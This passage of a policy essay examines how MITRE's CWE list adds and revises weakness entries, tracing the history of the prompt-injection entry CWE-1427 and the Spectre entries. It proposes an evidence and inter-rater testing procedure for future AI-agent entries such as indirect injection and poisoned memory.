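Relying on one sponsor is risky. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract for CVE and related programmes, including CWE, was about to expire, and CISA extended it at the last moment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* argues that these funding problems exposed fundamental weaknesses in how CVE is set up, and that vulnerability identification will fragment if nobody acts. A government or company that lost confidence in CWE might also start its own list.

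Sponsors can also affect priorities. In an older note on community feedback, MITRE acknowledged that it might give high priority to minor changes that interested its sponsors. CISA has an interest in this question, since its staff have argued publicly that AI is software and needs no separate treatment. There is no sign that CISA has told MITRE what to do about agents, and MITRE has good reasons of its own for a similar view. Even so, MITRE should publish its reasons when it accepts or rejects an agent entry, so that outsiders can judge them.

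### Twenty months for prompt injection, six years for Spectre

The history of CWE-1427 in CIRCL's copy goes back further than June 2024, when Rattray made the submission that led to the entry within five months. MITRE may therefore have been slower than those five months suggest.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 March 2023 | A contributor called Manjesh24 submits an entry on prompt injection |
| 22 August 2023 | A second contributor, JosephTLucas, submits another |
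| 10 June 2024 | MITRE announces the CWE AI Working Group |
| 21 June 2024 | Max Rattray of Praetorian submits the version that becomes CWE-1427 |
| 13 September 2024 | Date recorded for the working group's feedback |
| 19 November 2024 | MITRE publishes the entry in CWE 4.16 |

The process took nearly 20 months, longer than the 14 months Microsoft needed to revise its taxonomy. The published entry includes parts of both 2023 submissions, so they had some merit. The history doesn't show why neither led to an entry sooner. They may have been incomplete, or MITRE may have lacked people who knew enough about language models. The second explanation fits the timing, since progress was quick once the working group existed.

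Outsiders would have found it hard to follow the early stages. Summers (2022), who leads the CWE programme, told a mailing list in March 2022 that submissions went into a private queue. Two years later, people could see them in a repository but had to email MITRE for access. MITRE made the repository fully public only in April 2025, when it announced the change.

The Spectre attacks on processors, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, are an older precedent. Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting the work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its cache, a small fast memory. Spectre attacks provoke wrong predictions and use those traces to work out secret data. As with the office assistant, the components were largely working as designed, and preventing the problem completely would have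 meant giving up much of what made the design useful.

In March 2018, within three months of Spectre's disclosure, MITRE published CWE-1037, a broad entry on processor optimisations that undermine security checks, with Spectre among its examples. A narrower entry on transient execution, which is work that the processor later discards, followed in 2021. But the detailed entries, CWE-1420 to CWE-1423, did not appear until 29 February 2024, more than six years after the disclosure.

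Most of that time passed before anyone submitted the set. MITRE's *CWE-1420* shows that Scott Constable of Intel submitted it on 19 September 2023, so MITRE's process took only about five months. Specialists from AMD, Arm, Cycuity and Riscure contributed through a working group. Intel was describing a weakness in its own products, so it had the best knowledge of the problem but also a reason to minimise it. Involving two of its competitors was a reasonable safeguard.

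The structure of these entries would also suit agents. CWE-1420 covers the general weakness, and its three children cover different mechanisms, such as secrets that remain in shared parts of a processor. MITRE tells mappers to use the general entry only if none of the children fits. MITRE could likewise start with a general entry for agents that obey unauthorised text, then add children for indirect injection and poisoned memory once it had enough cases. This shouldn't take six years, though, because companies are already giving agents access to mail and files.

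### Two versions of CWE at once

MITRE released CWE 5.0 and CWE 4.21 on the same day, 28 October 2026. Version 4.21 carries the update in the older data format, so tools that can't yet read the new one will keep working. Some of the new information appears in version 4.21 only as notes.

MITRE released the same list in two formats, which is a considerate way to change a data format. But it did not do the equivalent of ICD-10's double coding, which would have meant labeling each vulnerability in a set under both the old and the new entries. As a result, there is still no comparability ratio to show how the revised CWE-356 has changed the count for missing approval.

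MITRE has done something similar. For the 2025 Top 25, it gave CNAs a copy of the data in July so that they could review the labels, then collected the records again in November. It could test a new entry with the same CNAs before publishing it.

### A revision procedure for agent entries

MITRE's content team should keep the final decision, because somebody has to keep nearly a thousand weaknesses consistent with one another, and a vote among people who build or sell agents would not achieve that. But the team should first get separate advice on two questions, as WHO does. Specialists who attack and build agents would advise on whether the mistake is real and distinct. CNAs and people who use CWE statistics would advise on whether they could apply the entry and how it would change existing counts. Members of both groups should declare whether they make or sell an affected product.

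The evidence MITRE requires should depend on whether an entry is provisional or permanent. A provisional entry needs only a plausible mechanism and a few documented cases. For a permanent entry, submitters should have to show, in at least five products from three suppliers, that fixing the closest weakness already listed does not stop the attack, but the proposed remedy does. Both numbers are matters of judgement. Fewer would make it hard to tell a recurring mistake from one company's odd design, and many more would delay an entry for years. An entry based on a single disastrous case should stay provisional until similar cases are found.

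**Independent analysts should then test the definition.** Suppose MITRE assembles 30 cases that its reviewers think belong in the new entry and 30 near misses, such as jailbreaks and ordinary command injection. Analysts from different organisations who did not help write the definition decide separately whether each case belongs. They should see the supplier's technical details where possible, because public descriptions are often not detailed enough.

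If two analysts each accept 30 of 60 cases and agree on 48, their agreement is 80 per cent. They would agree on half by chance, so Cohen's kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. That would be a reasonable minimum, but with only 60 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.8. MITRE should therefore pay as much attention to the 12 disagreements as to the score. If most of them concern what counts as an agent's memory, for example, it can rewrite that part and repeat the test on new cases.

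The analysts should also label the same cases using only the existing entries. The DSM-5 field trials omitted this kind of comparison for autism. If analysts agree with each other just as well using the existing entries, and those entries lead developers to the right repair, MITRE doesn't need the new entry.

Double coding should continue for a year after publication. The table shows how it might work for 40 invented records and a new entry for indirect injection.

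| Old label | Records under the old list | Same label under the new list | Moved to the new entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1427 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| CWE-77 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| CWE-74 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The comparability ratio for CWE-1427 is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. If CNAs assigned it to 15 records the following year, the count would seem to have fallen by a quarter from 20, although it would have risen by a quarter from the adjusted figure of 12. The new entry has no ratio because its count under the old list was zero, so MITRE would need to publish the whole table, not just the ratios.

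CNAs already have trouble supplying one label, so MITRE or volunteers should do the double coding. CWE-1427 might gain about 130 records in a year. If two people each spent 20 minutes on every record, the work would take under 90 hours. The broader injection entries would take much longer, but a random sample of their records would be enough.

MITRE should also publish these changes at the start of June. The data for its 2025 Top 25 ran from June to June, so an entry published in October would split a year's records between two definitions. Urgent cases could use a provisional code until then.

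Provisional and permanent entries need different retirement rules. A provisional code would have its two-year limit. MITRE should not retire a permanent entry just because few new records use it, since developers may have learned to prevent the mistake and might forget how if the advice disappeared. It should retire one only if the repair test shows that another entry now covers the same mistake, or if analysts still can't apply the entry consistently after a revision.

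CNAs could no longer use a retired entry for new records, but its number and text should remain available, with a link to any replacement. MITRE should never reuse its number for a different weakness. Old records should keep their original label next to any new one, with the date and reason for the change, so that a later reviewer who disagrees can reverse it.
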